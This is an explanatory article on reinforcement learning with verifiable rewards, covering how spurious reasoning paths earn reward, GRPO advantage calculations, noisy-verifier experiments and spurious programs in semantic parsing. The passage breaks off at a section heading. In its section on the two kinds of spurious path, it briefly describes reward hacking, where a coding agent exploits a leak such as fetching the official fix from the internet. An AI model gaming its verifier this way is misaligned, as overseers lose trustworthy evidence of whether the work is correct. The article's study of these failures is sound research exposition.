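# Reweighting reasoning paths by feedback, and whether it settles on wrong reasoning that earns reward

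## How feedback changes the weight of a reasoning path

Many AI systems learn by attempting problems and having an automatic check pass or fail the results. The system then becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to a pass. When the system is a language model and the check runs without human judges, researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Other systems leave the model unchanged and raise or lower the scores of stored notes or past solutions based on results. Both methods depend on the quality of the check, because wrong reasoning that passes also gains weight. Researchers disagree about whether further training corrects the mistake or settles on it.

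A program can pass its tests even when its method is wrong. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 small programming problems. The task is to return the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's program sorts the common elements but then converts the sorted list to a set, which can undo the sorting because Python sets do not keep order. HumanEval tested the program on three pairs of lists. One pair had nothing in common, one shared 2 and 3, and one shared 2, 3 and 4. These numbers happened to stay in order after the conversion, so the program passed. When both lists are 6, 8, 1, it returns the numbers in the wrong order.

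The program is a reasoning path, which is the sequence of steps, program or stored method by which a system gets from a question to a result. The verifier determines the reward. Here it is three tests, but it can also be an answer key, a rule or another model. The reward is the number the verifier returns, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. A reward that depends only on the final result is outcome feedback. Reward differs from correctness, which requires the right output on every valid input, including untested ones. Only the reward enters the learning rule. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) makes this point about the most common training algorithm, which uses the verifier's verdicts without checking whether they are true.

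The gap between reward and correctness is hard to close. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) explains that a test suite covers only a fraction of the possible inputs. A second model trained to judge quality doesn't have this limit, but it only approximates correctness, and training against it drifts toward outputs that score well without being right. Formal verification covers every input, but it needs a precise statement of what the program must do and usually extra annotations to help with the proof. Most everyday tasks don't come with these.

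### Two kinds of spurious path

A path that earns reward without being correct is a spurious path. The list program is an example of a false positive, a wrong result that the verifier accepts. A false negative is a right result that the verifier rejects. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), which deals with rewards for coding agents, notes that false positives reinforce incorrect behaviour while false negatives penalise correct behaviour. It also treats reward hacking as a special case of the false positive. An ordinary false positive occurs because the tests check too little, whereas in reward hacking the agent actively exploits a leak, for instance by fetching the official fix from the internet.

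The passive sort is common enough to matter. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small coding models on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks with about three tests each, and then ran the rewarded programs through a larger suite of about 105 tests per task. In the main experiment, 2,821 rewarded programs failed the larger suite. Zhang audited all of them and found that 48% were actually wrong. Many of the rest had failed because of defects in the larger suite, such as tests that reject correct code or inputs the task does not allow, so anyone counting false positives should check the second verifier too. A test suite that accepts a wrong program once will also accept that program every time it turns up.

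The other kind of spurious path reaches the right result through wrong reasoning. *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this a flawed positive and defines it as a solution whose final answer matches the answer key although at least one of its steps is logically invalid. It gives an example from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Alice picks a set A of positive integers. Bob lists every finite nonempty set of positive integers whose largest element belongs to A, and his list has 2,024 sets. The task is to find the sum of the elements of A.

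Each element a of A contributes 2^(a−1) sets to Bob's list, because each smaller positive integer can be included or left out. The solver therefore has to write 2,024 as a sum of distinct powers of two, which gives A = {4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11} and a sum of 55. The model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, subtracted 1 from each count without justification and then tried only sets of the form {1, 2, …, n}. It chose n = 10 even though its count for that set was 1,033, far from 2,024. Because the numbers from 1 to 10 also add up to 55, its final answer was correct despite the wrong reasoning.

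Grading against an answer key gives this full reward. A longer test suite would have caught the error in the list program, but the flaw in the AIME solution can only be caught by reading the steps, because the final answer, 55, is correct. Ding and colleagues had a larger model, Qwen3-32B, read solutions from three language models, and it judged 20–40% of those with correct answers to be flawed. The figure depends on how strict the judge is. Several of the models they tried as judges flagged minor issues such as unsimplified fractions.

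### The rule for updating a score

The simplest way to turn rewards into weight is to attach a score to each path and move it after every use:

new score = old score + learning rate × (reward − old score)

The bracket is the gap between what happened and what the score predicted. The learning rate, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that gap that one update closes. Suppose a path starts at 0.5, the learning rate is 0.2, and the path passes twice and then fails:

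- Reward 1: 0.5 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.6
- Reward 1: 0.6 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.68
- Reward 0: 0.68 + 0.2 × (0 − 0.68) = 0.544

The one failure took away most of what two passes had added, partly because the score had further to fall than to rise and partly because recent rewards count for more. Multiplying out the three steps shows the second effect. The final score is the sum of 0.2 times the last reward, 0.16 times the one before, 0.128 times the first, and 0.512 times the starting value. Each further update multiplies every older weight by 0.8, so the influence of any one reward shrinks geometrically. It halves in about three updates at a rate of 0.2, and in about 34 at 0.02.

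A high rate therefore makes the score adapt quickly but fluctuate more, while a low rate keeps it steady but slow to adapt. At a rate of 0.5, the same three rewards raise the path's score from 0.5 to 0.875 and then lower it to 0.44. At 0.02, the score stays between 0.50 and 0.52. Wrong paths can score well at either rate. One lucky pass can put a bad method on top when the rate is high, and a bad method that already has a high score loses it slowly when the rate is low. Starting from 0.95, a score falls below 0.5 after three failures in a row at a rate of 0.2, but only after 32 at 0.02.

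The rate can also shrink over time. If the k-th update uses a rate of 1/k, the score is the average of all rewards so far, and proofs of convergence exist for rules of this sort. But after many updates the score barely moves when conditions change. Poole and Mackworth's textbook notes in section *13.3 Temporal Differences* that no rule can guarantee convergence to the average and still adapt when the process behind the rewards changes. It describes a compromise, a rate of (r + 1)/(r + k) for some positive r. With r = 9, the eleventh reward counts as much as the previous ten together, but the rate keeps falling and the score converges.

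The score converges to the path's average *reward*. Suppose the list program is always run on the same three tests and passes every time. At a rate of 0.2, the rule raises its score from 0.5 to about 0.95 after ten uses, as designed.

### Where the weight is kept

A score matters only if it affects what the system does next. The system's policy is the set of probabilities with which it chooses among reasoning paths, and feedback can change these probabilities in two places.

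One option is to store past solutions or notes outside the model, each with a score, and give the high-scoring ones to a language model whose own parameters stay frozen. *MemRL* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the score rule above to stored memories. An engineer can open such a store, read the score of a suspicious item and reset it.

The other place to store the weight is the model itself. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and so to every complete answer. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make rewarded answers more probable. The model's preference for the convert-to-a-set method is not stored as a separate number but spread over parameters that are also used for other problems, so it is harder to find and undo.

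The standard tool for this is the policy gradient, the direction in which to move the model's parameters to make a given answer more probable. The training algorithm moves them in that direction when the answer did better than expected and in the opposite direction when it did worse. The size of that difference, positive or negative, is the answer's advantage. Algorithms differ mainly in how they calculate what to expect. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek developed, compares each answer with other answers to the same problem. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes GRPO as the dominant choice for training reasoning models.

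Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, lay out one round of it in four steps. The model produces a group of complete attempts at a problem, called rollouts. The verifier gives each a reward. The algorithm turns the rewards into advantages:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Then it multiplies each rollout's advantage by the gradient of that rollout's log-probability, averages these products over the group, and moves the parameters by the average times the learning rate. Practical versions also clip the update to limit how far the probabilities can shift at once.

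Suppose two of four rollouts on the list problem pass, one with a correct program and the other with the incorrect program that converts to a set. The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so each passing program gets an advantage of +1 and each failing one gets −1. Training reinforces the correct and incorrect passing programs equally because they earn the same reward.

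Now suppose the incorrect program is the only one to pass. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The incorrect program gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each, so only the wrong method is reinforced. In Zhang's experiment, which used groups of eight, every passing program failed the larger test suite in 12–14% of the groups with at least one pass, though, as above, some of those programs may have been fine. If all four rollouts pass, or all four fail, the standard deviation is zero. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) states the usual convention for such groups, which is to set every advantage to zero, so the model learns nothing from them.

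Dividing by the standard deviation makes rare successes count for more. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that for one pass in a group of eight, leaving out the division shrinks the advantage by nearly a factor of three. Some recent work leaves it out, including *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026). In the example, the lone wrong program would then get +0.75 instead of +1.73, so training would still reinforce it, but less strongly.

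A simplified model from Rad and colleagues, in which a single parameter sets the probability p of a bad answer, illustrates how far such a push moves the policy. The gradient is 1 − p for a rollout with the bad answer and −p for any other. Suppose p starts at 0.25 and the group of four is the one in which only the bad program passed. The bad program contributes 1.73 × 0.75, or about 1.30. Each of the three failures contributes −0.58 × −0.25, or about 0.14, which also raises p, because making the alternatives less likely makes the bad answer more likely. The average over the group is 0.43. With a learning rate of 1, chosen only to make the effect visible, this update raises p from 0.25 to 0.34.

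Under the score rule, a path's stored score settles near its average reward, so a path that passes six times in ten ends up with a score around 0.6. Policy gradients have no such target, so a path with an above-average reward keeps gaining probability as long as the groups contain something worse to compare it with, even if its lead is small.

### Three routes to a wrong end point

Lock-in occurs when a system chooses a spurious path so often that further feedback no longer dislodges it. The simplest of the three ways a system can end up favouring the wrong path requires no faulty feedback. Suppose a sound method works nine times in ten and a poor one six times in ten, both start with a score of 0.5, and the system always uses the method with the higher score. The sound method goes first and fails because of an arithmetic slip. At a learning rate of 0.2, its score drops to 0.4. The system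 switches to the poor method and keeps using it as long as that method's score remains above 0.4. The sound method's score doesn't recover, because a method's score changes only when the system uses it. Every reward was accurate, but the system had an unlucky early trial and did not retest the sound method.

The second route is a verifier that makes mistakes. More trials don't fix this, at least when the mistake repeats. The list program passes the same three tests on its thousandth run as on its first, and the extra runs only make its high score look better supported.

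The third is shared credit. Outcome feedback gives one reward to a whole chain of steps, and GRPO in its usual form gives every token in a response the same advantage, as *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* explains. In the AIME solution, the step that wrongly subtracts 1 is reinforced as much as the final addition. Score-keeping systems can have the same problem. MemRL, for example, updates every memory it gave the model, whether or not the memory helped. A useless step can therefore gain weight because it appears alongside useful ones, even when the verifier is right about the answer.

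How much this matters is disputed, though some of the four main views are compatible. The most reassuring view is that faulty feedback slows learning without changing its end point, as long as the verifier accepts right results more often than wrong ones. Rad and colleagues sum this up as "rate, not fate". The opposing view is that rewarded errors reinforce themselves, because a path that earns reward comes up more often and so gets more chances to earn it again. Others argue that rewarding right answers is enough to favour sound reasoning, because sound reasoning reaches right answers more reliably than guesswork. Still others hold that reweighting only selects among paths the model already has. In Rad and colleagues' equations, a path that starts with zero probability stays at zero however long training runs.

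## The view that faulty feedback slows learning without changing its end point

A verifier that accepts 90% of correct solutions and 60% of wrong ones makes many mistakes, but it is still more likely to reward a correct solution than a wrong one. An algorithm that reinforces solutions with above-average rewards should therefore, on average, move the model towards correct solutions, only more slowly than with a perfect verifier. Rad and colleagues express this argument as an equation for GRPO.

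The verifier enters their equation mainly through Youden's index, J, which comes from the rating of diagnostic tests:

J = share of right solutions accepted − share of wrong solutions accepted

The verifier above has J = 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. A perfect verifier has J = 1, and one that tosses a coin has J = 0. J differs from accuracy. If a model is right nine times in ten, a verifier that accepts everything is 90% accurate, but its J is 0 because right and wrong solutions earn the same reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same two error rates to correct the training signal.

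### The equation for the probability of a wrong solution

Take a single problem, and let p be the probability that the model's next solution is wrong. Write a for the share of right solutions that the verifier accepts. The average reward is then

q = a − Jp

With a = 0.9 and J = 0.3, for example, the average reward q falls from 0.9 when the model is always right to 0.6 when it is always wrong. Each reward is 0 or 1, so their standard deviation is σ = √(q(1 − q)).

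In a large group, the mean and standard deviation that GRPO uses to calculate advantages come close to q and σ, so a right solution has an average advantage of (a − q)/σ, which equals Jp/σ. For a wrong solution the average is −J(1 − p)/σ. The gap between the two is

advantage gap = J/σ

At p = 0.5, a perfect verifier gives q = 0.5 and σ = 0.5, so the gap is 2. The 0.9/0.6 verifier gives q = 0.75 and σ of about 0.43, so the gap is about 0.69. In small groups the gap differs in size but still has the same sign as J, as long as the verifier's errors are independent across rollouts.

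The next step turns advantages into a change in the model. The parameter in the simplified model introduced earlier is the log-odds of a wrong solution, log(p/(1 − p)). Weighting each class's average advantage by its frequency and its gradient (1 − p for wrong solutions, −p for right ones), and adding the two, gives

average change in log-odds = −η (J/σ) p(1 − p)

where η is the learning rate. A small change in the log-odds changes the probability by p(1 − p) times as much, which brings in the same factor again:

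average change in p per update = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

At p = 0.5 the last factor is 1/16, so one update lowers p by 0.125η with the perfect verifier and by about 0.043η with the noisy 0.9/0.6 verifier. The noisy verifier moves the model in the same direction at about a third of the speed.

The equation describes the average update, and a single group can move p in the opposite direction. The group of four in which only the incorrect list program passed raised p from 0.25 to 0.34 at a learning rate of 1. With the 0.9/0.6 verifier at the same rate, the average update for large groups lowers p from 0.25 to about 0.22. Rad and colleagues compare the fluctuations around this average to genetic drift, the random change in gene frequencies in a small population. The fluctuations shrink with the square root of the group size, so quadrupling the rollouts per group halves them.

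### What happens above, at and below zero

When p lies strictly between 0 and 1, everything in the equation apart from J is positive, so the sign of J alone determines whether p rises or falls on average. If J is positive, p falls towards 0 from any starting point in that range. If J is zero, the average change is zero and only sampling noise moves p. If J is negative, as when the verifier accepts 50% of right solutions and 60% of wrong ones, p rises towards 1 and more training makes the model worse.

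How fast the error disappears depends on σ. With a perfect verifier, almost every rollout passes once p is small, so σ shrinks towards zero and dividing by it magnifies the few remaining failures. The error then falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is the number of updates. This also holds for a verifier that accepts some wrong solutions, if it never rejects a right one. If the verifier rejects some right solutions, rewards keep varying even when the model has stopped making mistakes, so σ stays well above zero. The error then falls only in proportion to 1/t.

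By the equation, starting from p = 0.5, training with the 0.9/0.6 verifier takes about three times as many updates as training with the perfect one to bring p down to 25%, about six times as many to reach 1%, and about sixteen times as many to reach 0.1%. Rad and colleagues' rule of thumb that halving J to 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps is too optimistic when the verifier sometimes rejects right solutions and the goal is a very low error rate. Even if the end point is the same in theory, reaching it may take more updates than any realistic training budget allows.

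### Which path wins when several earn the same reward

A problem usually has more than one correct method, and Rad and colleagues also analyze how these compete. The verifier scores them the same way, so each has the same average advantage. But a more common method appears in more rollouts and is reinforced more often, so its lead grows.

Suppose three correct methods account for 50%, 30% and 20% of the model's right solutions. When J is positive, a method's share grows only if it is larger than the sum of the squared shares, here 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. The first method's share therefore grows and the other two shrink. The threshold rises as the first method gains, but it never exceeds the largest share, and the order of the methods never changes. The first method ends up accounting for all the right solutions. More than one method would remain only if there were an exact tie for the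 largest share.

Among wrong solutions, the effect is reversed. The most common wrong path loses probability fastest, so the remaining errors spread over many paths, which slows their removal. Both effects depend on the kind of update. With a natural-gradient update, which rescales each step according to how strongly it changes the probabilities, equally rewarded methods would keep the same relative probabilities, apart from sampling noise.

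All paths that the verifier treats as equal compete with each other, whether or not they are correct. If the model initially gives the incorrect list program a higher probability than the correct ones, the same mathematics implies that the incorrect program will come to dominate.

### Clipping and the pull towards the starting model

Rad and colleagues show that clipping leaves the equation unchanged to a first approximation, because the probabilities never reach the clipping limits if the learning rate is small enough. The argument doesn't cover larger steps. Clipping limits how far an answer's probability can rise when its advantage is positive and how far it can fall when its advantage is negative. These two limits need not match, so reversing a reward doesn't exactly reverse the update.

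A KL penalty has a bigger effect. It penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model, usually the one it started from, which pulls p back towards its starting value. With any such penalty, p settles at a single point strictly between 0 and 1. This point is below the starting value if J is positive, equal to it if J is zero, and above it if J is negative. The penalty therefore prevents total collapse under a misleading verifier, but it can't make the verifier useful.

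It also means that verifier errors change the end point. Suppose p starts at 0.5 and the penalty's strength is a tenth of the learning rate. The single-parameter version of the equation then gives a final p of about 7% with the perfect verifier and about 21% with the 0.9/0.6 verifier, because the weaker signal balances the penalty's pull earlier. The claim that noise affects only the speed of learning therefore applies to training without a KL penalty, as in Rad and colleagues' experiment.

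### The test on code generation

They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems, with eight rollouts per problem. They measured how many of 594 other problems it solved at the first attempt, which was about 12.8% before training. To produce verifiers with known error rates, they treated the result of the full test suite as the truth and flipped it at random, independently for each rollout. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 steps.

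| J | Wrong solutions accepted | Right solutions rejected | Solved after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The direction matches the prediction in every row. The collapse at J = −0.1 is surprisingly fast for a value so close to zero. Rad and colleagues suggest that overlong answers contributed. The training software gave these answers zero reward whatever their content, which may have lowered the real J.

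The experiment gives much weaker evidence about the end point. The verifier with J = 0.7 produced about 72% of the perfect verifier's gain, and the two with J = 0.3 produced 40% and 23%. These gains are consistent both with runs slowly approaching the same level and with runs approaching different levels. Rad and colleagues say that 1,410 steps are too few to tell, and that they remain agnostic about the exact long-run behaviour.

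The two rows with J = 0.3 are also a problem for the paper's account, because false positives did more damage than false negatives. The paper's late-time rates imply the opposite, since learning should eventually be faster with a verifier that never rejects a right solution. The paper nevertheless presents the result as support for those rates.

The start of training offers a better explanation. With 87% of solutions wrong, J/σ is about 1.56 for the verifier that makes only false negatives and 0.68 for the one that makes only false positives, because rewards vary little when the verifier rejects almost everything. In groups of eight, the values are closer, at roughly 0.75 and 0.60, because most groups under the stricter verifier contain no pass and the model learns nothing from them. These figures rest on the crude assumption that every problem is equally hard, but they are higher for the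 verifier that did better.

### Experiments that flip rewards at random

Two other groups flipped the rewards for all rollouts of a problem together. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained models on 57,000 maths problems with four rollouts each. They used PPO, an older algorithm that estimates the expected reward with a second trained network instead of the group mean. With a fixed probability, they flipped all the rewards for a problem, so that wrong answers earned 1 and right answers 0.

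Qwen-2.5-7B started at about 5% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Its score peaked at 75.85% with accurate rewards and at 72.02% with 40% of the rewards flipped. Flipping a share f of the rewards gives J = 1 − 2f, so J was only 0.2 in the second case. Training collapsed when 50% were flipped, which makes J zero.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on 374 of the short Python tasks in MBPP, with 16 rollouts per task. The reward was the share of a task's three tests that a program passed. They flipped some of the feedback at random, with new flips each time a task came up, and evaluated the model with accurate tests on 90 other tasks. Averaged over two late checkpoints, the score was 89.0% after training with accurate rewards, less than 1 percentage point lower at flip rates from 5% to 20%, and 2 points lower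 at 30%.

The loss grew quickly at higher flip rates, reaching about 8 points at 40% and 30 points at 50% when measured by each run's best score. The small losses at low rates are uncertain. At 20%, the 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and it accounts only for variation between training runs on the same 90 tasks.

A short calculation by Plesner and colleagues explains why heavy noise can do little harm. Flipping every reward in a group reverses the sign of every advantage in it. If this happens to a share f of groups, the average advantage is 1 − 2f times the accurate one. At a 30% flip rate, the average signal before clipping keeps its direction and 40% of its strength. This noise comes close to affecting only the speed of learning, because it shrinks the signal by the same factor at every stage.

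Unlike whole-group flips, independent flips for each rollout add variation within the group, which raises σ. This matters most when the model is already good. If 10% of solutions are wrong and the flip rate is 10%, the advantage gap for large groups with rewards of 0 or 1 is 3.33 with accurate rewards, 2.67 with whole-group flips and 2.08 with independent flips.

Lv and colleagues chose whole-question flips because they expected independent flips to slow learning without much effect on final performance. Plesner and colleagues, however, found that independent flips did more damage. At a 10% rate, Qwen3 8B reached a best score of 0.864 with independent flips and 0.891 with whole-question flips, and GLM4 9B reached 0.866 and 0.900. Some of these settings had only one or two runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but the equation is a reason to expect one.

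### Why the tolerances differ

The three experiments differed considerably in how much of the accurate-reward gain survived. With J = 0.2, Qwen-2.5-7B kept about 95% of it in maths and Qwen3 8B about 80% in code, judged by their best scores. Rad and colleagues' model kept at most 40%, even though its verifier was better (J = 0.3).

The form of the noise probably explains part of this, since theirs was the only one of these three comparisons with independent flips. Training length also matters. The maths runs had levelled off after about 150 steps, so a slower run had time to catch up, whereas Rad and colleagues' code runs may have stopped before levelling off. Reporting best scores also makes noisy runs look better, because a run that later declines is still scored at its peak.

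Another likely reason is that some of the gains never depended on an accurate verifier. Lv and colleagues rewarded phrases such as "we know that" and "first, I need to" instead of correct answers. Qwen-2.5-7B still reached 70.21% on MATH-500, though its performance later declined as its answers grew too long to finish. They infer that the model had learned most of the necessary skills before this training. If so, it tolerated 40% flipped rewards because it needed little help from the verifier, and the result is weaker evidence that a noisy verifier can teach something hard.

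Plesner and colleagues' results have a similar complication, because they gave −0.25 to any response without a properly marked code block and never flipped this penalty. Even at a 50% flip rate, where the test results carried no information on average, the best score rose from 0.487 before training to about 0.60. Some of the improvement at lower flip rates may also have come from learning to finish answers in the required format, but their records don't show how much.

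The effect of flips also depends on the model. Under the same maths training, Qwen-2.5-3B also tolerated 40% flips, although it learned more slowly. Llama-3.1-8B fell to 0% on MATH-500 at 30% flips, even though J was still positive, at 0.4, and the equation for GRPO would predict slow improvement. Lv and colleagues attribute the failure to Llama's weaker reasoning. PPO may have contributed. When every answer to a problem is wrong, a flip gives them all an unexpectedly high reward, and PPO reinforces them. GRPO would learn nothing from these answers because their rewards are all the same.

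There is little evidence from outside maths and code. Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on 250 graduate-level science questions and tested it on 198 harder ones. The best score rose from 0.540 to 0.600 with accurate rewards and to 0.603 with 30% of rewards flipped, but they ran each setting only once. Their experiments also don't show whether false positives are worse than false negatives. They varied the two rates separately, but because their noise applies to whole groups, swapping the rates produces the same learning signal, apart from the effect of the format penalty.

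### The conditions the result needs

The equation assumes that all wrong solutions to a problem have the same chance of acceptance, and likewise all right ones. This holds when feedback is flipped at random. A real test suite may accept one particular wrong program every time and reject all the others. Suppose it accepts 90% of right solutions, and 10% of wrong solutions initially use a method that always passes while the rest fail. J is then 0.8, and p falls. But training removes the wrong solutions that fail, so the share that pass grows. Once the test suite accepts every wrong solution that remains, J is −0.1 and p starts to rise.

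When error rates change over time, as Rad and colleagues allow, the sign of J gives only the current direction, so measuring it once before training can't guarantee where training ends. Plesner and colleagues say that their controlled noise doesn't represent persistent blind spots. When they used a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to judge whether programs would pass, it recognised over 90% of the correct results, yet the model trained on its judgements had a best score of 0.704, against 0.900 with real tests. *Noisy Data Breaks RLVR*, published by the investment firm Bridgewater in August 2026, disputes the broader claim that this kind of training is robust to noisy data.

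The model must also produce some correct solutions at the start, and a small chance of doing so may not be enough in practice. Under the equation, learning with a perfect verifier is about 127 times slower when 99% of solutions are wrong than when 50% are. At 99%, only about 8% of groups of eight rollouts contain a correct solution.

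## The view that rewarded errors reinforce themselves

Rad and colleagues' mathematical analysis implies that when two programs earn equal reward, the more common one increases its lead over the other, even if it is the wrong one. Some researchers see this as the main danger of learning from outcome feedback, because a wrong path that gets ahead early would stay ahead.

The argument is older than RLVR and comes from research in the 2010s on semantic parsing, the task of translating a sentence into a program that a computer can run. Writing the right program for every training sentence takes experts, so researchers often trained on answers alone and rewarded any program that produced the right one. *Neural Symbolic Machines* (Liang, Berant and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a program that looks up a person's place of birth instead of their place of death, which still passes if the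 two are the same. *Learning to Generalize from Sparse and Underspecified Rewards* (Agarwal, Liang and colleagues, 2019) uses the question of which nation won the most silver medals. In its table the answer is the USA, which also has the most gold medals and the top rank, so programs that look up gold medals or rank earn the same reward as the one that looks up silver.

Guu, Pasupat and colleagues (2017), in *From Language to Programs*, explained how such programs could displace correct ones. In one of their tasks, people in coloured shirts and hats stand in numbered positions, and the system is given a sentence describing a move, along with the scenes before and after it. In one example, the man in the yellow hat moves to the left of the woman in blue. The correct program finds the person with the yellow hat and moves him to the left of the person with the blue shirt. A spurious program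 moves the person with the red shirt to position 1. It produces the same final scene because the man happens to be wearing a red shirt and position 1 is to the left of the woman. Rewarding this program teaches the model that "man in the yellow hat" means the person with a red shirt.

Across their three tasks, Guu and colleagues found an average of at least 1,600 programs per training example that gave the right final state. Almost all were spurious. A program can pick out a person by shirt, hat or position, and these options multiply when an example contains several moves.

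### How an early lead grows

Part of the advantage comes from exploration, in a pattern Guu and colleagues call "the rich get richer". The system uses its current policy to search for passing programs, so it mostly tries programs that already have a high probability. If the correct program has a low probability, the system rarely tries it and so rarely reinforces it.

Spurious programs usually start out with more probability than correct ones because there are so many of them. Many are also short, and a model that picks each token almost at random is much more likely to complete a short program than a long one. In Guu and colleagues' illustration, the spurious program starts out about 100 times as likely as the longer correct one. If the probabilities were 10% and 0.1%, with groups of eight rollouts, as in much current training, the spurious program would appear in 57% of groups and the correct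 one in 0.8%.

Trying every program would not remove the advantage, because the update also depends on current probabilities. For a single example, the expected reward is the total probability of all the programs that pass. Policy-gradient methods maximise the sum of these totals over the training examples. Researchers in semantic parsing more often maximised their product, known as the marginal likelihood. With either objective, the gradient adds up the directions that make each passing program more probable, multiplied by a weight:

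weight under expected reward = p

weight under marginal likelihood = p ÷ total probability of all passing programs

The program's current probability is p. If the two programs above are the only ones that pass, their weights are 0.1 and 0.001 under expected reward, and about 0.99 and 0.01 under marginal likelihood. Marginal likelihood gives every example a total weight of 1, so hard examples count as much as easy ones. But both objectives divide the weight within an example in the same proportion, so about 99% of this example's update goes to the spurious program in either case.

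In a simplified model where each program has its own adjustable parameter, one step at a learning rate of 1 takes the spurious program from 100 times as likely as the correct one to about 109 times under expected reward, and to about 240 times under marginal likelihood. The average reward rises in both cases, so tracking it would not reveal the problem. *Towards Unbiased Exploration in Partial Label Learning* (Zombori, Rissaki and colleagues, 2023) later showed that training with marginal likelihood eventually puts all the probability on one accepted output if no other training examples interfere.

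### Randomised search and more even weights

Guu and colleagues changed both the search and the weights. Beam search, the usual method, builds programs one token at a time and keeps a fixed number of the most likely partial programs at each step. Their version fills each place on this list with a random candidate with some probability, such as 15%, and otherwise with the most likely candidate left.

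Their "meritocratic" update raises each marginal-likelihood weight to a power β and rescales them to sum to 1. At β = 1 the weights don't change. At β = 0.5 the 99-to-1 split becomes about 91 to 9, and at β = 0 all passing programs that the search finds get equal weight. In the simplified model, one step at β = 0 cuts the spurious program's lead from 100 times to about 91 times.

The table shows the median, over five training runs, of how often the model reached the right final state after five instructions. Alchemy involves mixing and pouring, Tangrams involves rearranging shapes, and Scene is the task with shirts and hats.

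| Search | Weights | Alchemy | Tangrams | Scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 32 programs | β = 1 | 23.2% | 0.0% | 20.1% |
| Ordinary, 128 programs | β = 1 | 46.4% | 28.6% | 13.9% |
| 15% random, 32 programs | β = 1 | 48.3% | 34.3% | 33.5% |
| 15% random, 32 programs | β = 0.25 | 48.9% | 29.0% | 29.7% |
| 15% random, 32 programs | β = 0 | 46.3% | 23.5% | 42.4% |
| 15% random, 32 programs | Expected reward | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

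Random search helped in all three tasks. In Scene, a list four times as long made the model worse, which fits the claim that the problem is which programs the search explores, not how many. In Alchemy, the longer list did almost as well as random search, so the main problem there seems to have been that the search covered too few programs. The near-zero results with expected-reward weights probably reflect slow learning, because the passing programs start with tiny probabilities and so hardly change the model.

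More even weights raised accuracy by 9 points in Scene but lowered it by 11 in Tangrams, where programs can refer to objects only by position and so have fewer ways to be spurious. With settings tuned for each task, the full method reached 46.2% in Scene, compared with 32.5% for ordinary beam search with marginal likelihood and 33.9% for REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm. In Tangrams, it only matched REINFORCE.

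In one training example, the model with ordinary beam search and marginal likelihood concentrated 89% of its probability on a single spurious program that gave both the person and the destination as numbers. With the full method, its most likely program had a probability of 12%, and several correct programs were near the top.

Equal weights keep correct programs from disappearing but don't favour them, so something else has to select them. If two programs pass and only one is correct, training at β = 0 on that example alone ends with half the probability on each. With 1,600 passing programs, nearly all spurious, an equal split would leave the correct ones with very little probability.

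### The same loop in a knowledge graph

*Multi-Hop Knowledge Graph Reasoning with Reward Shaping* (Lin, Socher and Xiong, 2018) describes the same problem in a different kind of system. A knowledge graph stores facts as links between things, such as a "located in" link from Hawaii to the United States. Many links are missing, so a trained agent answers questions by following the existing ones. It earns the full reward if it stops at a known right answer.

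An agent asked where Obama was born can follow an "endorsed by" link from Obama to McCain, a "lives in" link from McCain to the United States, and a "located in" link between the United States and Hawaii. The answer is right, but none of these links has anything to do with his birthplace. Lin and colleagues argue that such paths usually outnumber sound ones, so the agent tends to find them first and then explores more and more in their direction.

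Their remedy, action dropout, blocks a random selection of links at each step of the walk during training. An agent that has come to rely on the "endorsed by" link therefore sometimes has to try another. The blocking affects only which paths the agent samples, and the update still uses the unblocked policy.

They measured performance by mean reciprocal rank, which scores each question as 100 divided by the right answer's rank in the agent's list, then averages the scores. Removing action dropout lowered the average on all five graphs. The biggest drop was from 73.0 to 61.3 on a graph of medical terms, and the smallest was from 78.8 to 76.1 on one built from web pages. The agent also explored fewer distinct paths without action dropout.

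These scores measure answers, so a better score doesn't show that the paths are sound. In *Is Multi-Hop Reasoning Really Explainable?* (2021), Lv, Cao and colleagues found that people judged more than 60% of the paths from Lin and colleagues' system unreasonable. In one case a model correctly concluded that a man had died of natural causes, but its path ran through places of birth and death, which have no bearing on how a person dies. Natural causes are the most common manner of death, so a path through almost any large city would often give the right answer. Wider exploration doesn't remove a spurious path that is right this often.

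### Demanding more than one right result

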